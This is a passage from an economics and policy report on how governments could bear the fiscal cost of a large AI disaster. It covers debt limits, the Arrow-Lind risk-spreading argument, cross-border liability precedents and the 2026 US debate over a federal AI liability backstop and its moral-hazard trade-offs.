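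For the United States, the limit depends more on interest rates than on the size of the loss. Borrowing $6.4 trillion at 4% would cost $256 billion a year, or 5% of federal revenue, which is affordable. But the government already has roughly $30 trillion of debt. If investors lost confidence and demanded 2 percentage points more interest on both old and new debt, the extra cost would reach about $730 billion a year as old bonds matured, almost three times the interest on the disaster borrowing. At a loss of $30 trillion, even a 4% rate would bring the total interest bill to more than 40% of revenue. The United States would probably run into serious trouble somewhere between those two losses, but the exact point can't be predicted.

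Kenya, by contrast, owes about half of its public debt to foreign lenders, mostly in dollars and other foreign currencies, which its central bank cannot create. If a disaster cut the value of the Kenyan shilling by 20%, each dollar of debt would cost 25% more in shillings, just when the government needed to spend more and was collecting less tax. Zambia defaulted on its foreign bonds in 2020 and Sri Lanka did so in 2022, both after years of heavy borrowing that the pandemic made harder to repay.

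Natural disasters have exhausted the finances of small states. Hurricane Ivan caused damage worth about twice Grenada's annual output in 2004, and the government soon stopped paying its debts in full and renegotiated them with its creditors. New Zealand did much better after the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, which cost about 20% of a year's output. Most property owners had insurance, and foreign reinsurers paid a large part of the claims. The state still had to take over the earthquake claims of AMI, one of the country's largest home insurers. A small state could not count on similar reinsurance payments after an AI disaster if reinsurers had excluded AI.

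### Why a state can bear risk cheaply

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government can bear a large risk at little cost beyond the average loss. Their argument concerned public investments, such as dams with uncertain benefits, but it also applies to a government's promise to pay for disasters.

Someone who dislikes risk would pay a little more than the average loss to be rid of it. For small risks, this extra amount is about ½Aσ², where σ² is the variance of the loss and A measures how much the person dislikes risk. If n taxpayers share the loss equally, each has a variance of σ²/n², and the extra cost for all of them together is:

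n × ½A(σ²/n²) = Aσ²/2n

The total cost of bearing a risk shrinks towards zero as the number of taxpayers sharing it, n, grows. Each person's share of the loss is proportional to 1/n, but the cost of the risk to that person is proportional to 1/n².

Suppose 150 million taxpayers each have an income of $80,000 and a standard degree of risk aversion (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2). The government promises to pay for an AI disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If the disaster happens, the government taxes everyone equally that year to pay for it.

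| Loss | Share per taxpayer | Average cost a year | Extra cost of bearing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $667 | $1 billion | $8 million |
| $1 trillion | $6,667 | $10 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $10 trillion | $66,667 | $100 billion | $470 billion |

The risk adds less than 1% to the average cost of the $100 billion loss. By contrast, the private insurer in the earlier example, whose 1,000 policyholders depended on the same software, had to charge nearly nine times its average claims. This difference is a good argument for a public backstop against losses that are very large for insurers but small for the country.

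The argument fails for the largest loss. A hundredfold increase in the loss raises the cost of the risk almost 60,000-fold, because each taxpayer's share, $66,667, is most of a taxpayer's income. Governments can soften this by borrowing and spreading the tax over decades, as the United States did after the pandemic, but only if lenders still expect repayment.

### When spreading the loss fails

Arrow and Lind assumed that the outcome of the project was unrelated to the rest of national income. A severe AI disaster would probably violate this assumption, because it could close businesses and bring down share prices in the same weeks. Taxpayers would then pay when they were poorer. With the risk aversion used above, a dollar of tax hurts 23% more if incomes have fallen by 10%, and four times as much if they have halved. Spreading the bill over more taxpayers doesn't remove this effect, because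 the disaster has reduced all of their incomes.

Tax revenue can also fall much faster than output. In the 2009 budget year, US output shrank by less than 3%, but federal revenue dropped by about 17%, partly because falling share prices and profits reduced receipts from capital gains and corporate taxes. Since AI companies have produced most of the stock market's recent gains, an AI disaster could have a similar effect.

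Some losses cannot be divided. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, taxpayers could share the cost of compensating the families, but each death would still fall entirely on one person. The economist Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1973 that spreading a risk over more people does not reduce a harm that everyone suffers in full, such as the pollution of shared air. A lasting loss of trust in digital records would be similar, because if 150 million people could no longer rely on their bank balances, each of them would suffer the full harm.

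Government relief is also limited by the goods and labour that still exist after a disaster. A state that borrows in its own currency never has to run out of money, but creating more of it doesn't replace lost production. If a long blackout or an epidemic stopped a tenth of the country's production, relief payments would decide who received the remaining nine-tenths, and trying to pay everyone for the full loss would mostly raise prices.

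### Harm that crosses borders

The three companies behind most AI deployments are American, but a defect in one of their models could harm people in any country. The US terrorism programme covers only damage inside the United States, with a few exceptions such as US airlines, ships and diplomatic missions. No treaty makes one state pay for damage that an AI system causes in another.

Foreign victims could try to sue the developer in the United States, but courts there can send a case back to the country where the harm happened. They did so after a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, less than the $3.3 billion India had claimed.

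States rarely compensate each other either. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union paid nothing to the countries where fallout had contaminated farmland. Spacecraft are an exception, because a 1972 treaty makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground even if it was not careless. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed C$6 million and received C$3 million. The launching state is easy to identify, but the state responsible for an AI disaster might not be, since the disaster could involve an American model, a European company that adapted it and a criminal in a third country.

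Governments could bear even a very large loss if they shared it. If every country contributed to a $1 trillion loss in proportion to its output, the United States would pay about $260 billion, New Zealand $2.2 billion and Kenya $1.1 billion. Each share would be 2% to 5% of that government's annual revenue. Arrow and Lind made the same argument about spreading risk among taxpayers, and both arguments are weaker if the disaster damages every economy at once.

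The response to the pandemic gives little reason to expect such sharing. In August 2021 the International Monetary Fund created $650 billion of reserves for its members, its largest allocation ever. It distributed them in proportion to each country's share in the Fund, which mostly reflects economic size, so low-income countries received only about $21 billion.

### The 2026 debate over a US backstop for AI

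In October 2026, some industry officials called for the US government to provide a liability backstop for AI, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times. A backstop adds public money, so victims may receive more. Others discussed a liability shield, which reduces what a developer owes and therefore what victims receive. Price-Anderson combines the two by capping the operators' liability and suggesting that Congress will pay the rest.

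The Trump administration has so far preferred to rely on the courts. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Sacks has also suggested that insurers could help enforce a voluntary safety agreement by refusing to cover executives who had ignored a safety problem that staff had reported.

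Some people in government and the industry oppose a liability shield because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage risk, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. It also predicts that none of the competing AI bills in Congress will advance soon.

The main argument for a backstop is that it keeps insurance available. The Congressional Research Service says that terrorism insurance became widely available and largely affordable after the 2002 law. But the programme was meant to last only three years, while insurers built a private solution, and after more than two decades they appear to have had little success. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging, because private money did replace the federal guarantee. AI developers are more like reactor operators than owners of office buildings, since they are few, rich and responsible for the risk.

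A backstop could also give the government leverage over safety, because it could refuse to protect developers who did not meet its standards. Reactor operators need a federal licence and must accept inspections, but the terrorism programme sets no such conditions for policyholders, so Congress would have to write them into the law. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature*, from an earlier debate on cyberattacks, explains that the federal cybersecurity agency would define the precautions that such a scheme could require. Security vendors responded by recommending that the government make their own products compulsory, and an AI backstop might prompt similar recommendations.

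The objection to a backstop is that it would be a subsidy that makes developers less careful. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can spend $500 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion liability from 1% to 0.4%.

| Government's promise | What the developer would pay after the disaster | Yearly value of the precaution to the developer | Does it pay to take it? |
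|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| 80% of losses above $10 billion | $28 billion | $168 million | No |
| All losses above $500 billion | $100 billion | $600 million | Yes |

How much the government's promise harms safety therefore depends on the loss at which it begins. In the last row, the promise covers only losses beyond the developer's own value, so it does not affect the decision. It would matter a great deal to victims of a $1 trillion disaster, who could otherwise collect at most $500 billion, and probably much less because the company's value would collapse.

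Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the loss of caution that comes from expecting a government rescue. This weakens the case against a formal backstop, because developers may expect a rescue even if Congress promises nothing. With a formal scheme, the government could charge for that protection in advance and attach conditions. But Congress has shown little interest in charging. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that a House committee voted 49 to 2 in 2026 against an amendment to the terrorism programme that would have cut the federal share from 80% to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million and required a study of an annual fee for insurers. Free protection for AI developers would probably be just as hard to take away.

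There are already more detailed proposals for cyber insurance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the terrorism programme does not suit cyber risk. It recommended a separate federal reinsurance scheme with a loss trigger, a share of losses that insurers must keep, a cap on the total and a way to recover money afterwards. During the earlier debate, Lloyd's wanted a narrow scheme for state-backed attacks and attacks on infrastructure, while an association of corporate risk managers wanted one for every industry. Lawfare describes the broad version as a subsidy to make cyber insurance cheaper, and suggests that Lloyd's wanted to protect its own central fund from public competition. AI developers and insurers would have similar reasons to favour whichever design moved the most risk to the state.

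The most defensible government backstop for AI would start well above what developers and their mutual could pay, charge them a yearly fee and require outside safety inspections. Public money would then go to losses the government can bear more cheaply than anyone else, and developers would keep most of their incentive to prevent those losses. Trout and colleagues list government backstops among the arrangements that the largest AI risks may need. Congress would first have to settle whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm, because a backstop for liability claims can pay only when someone is liable.
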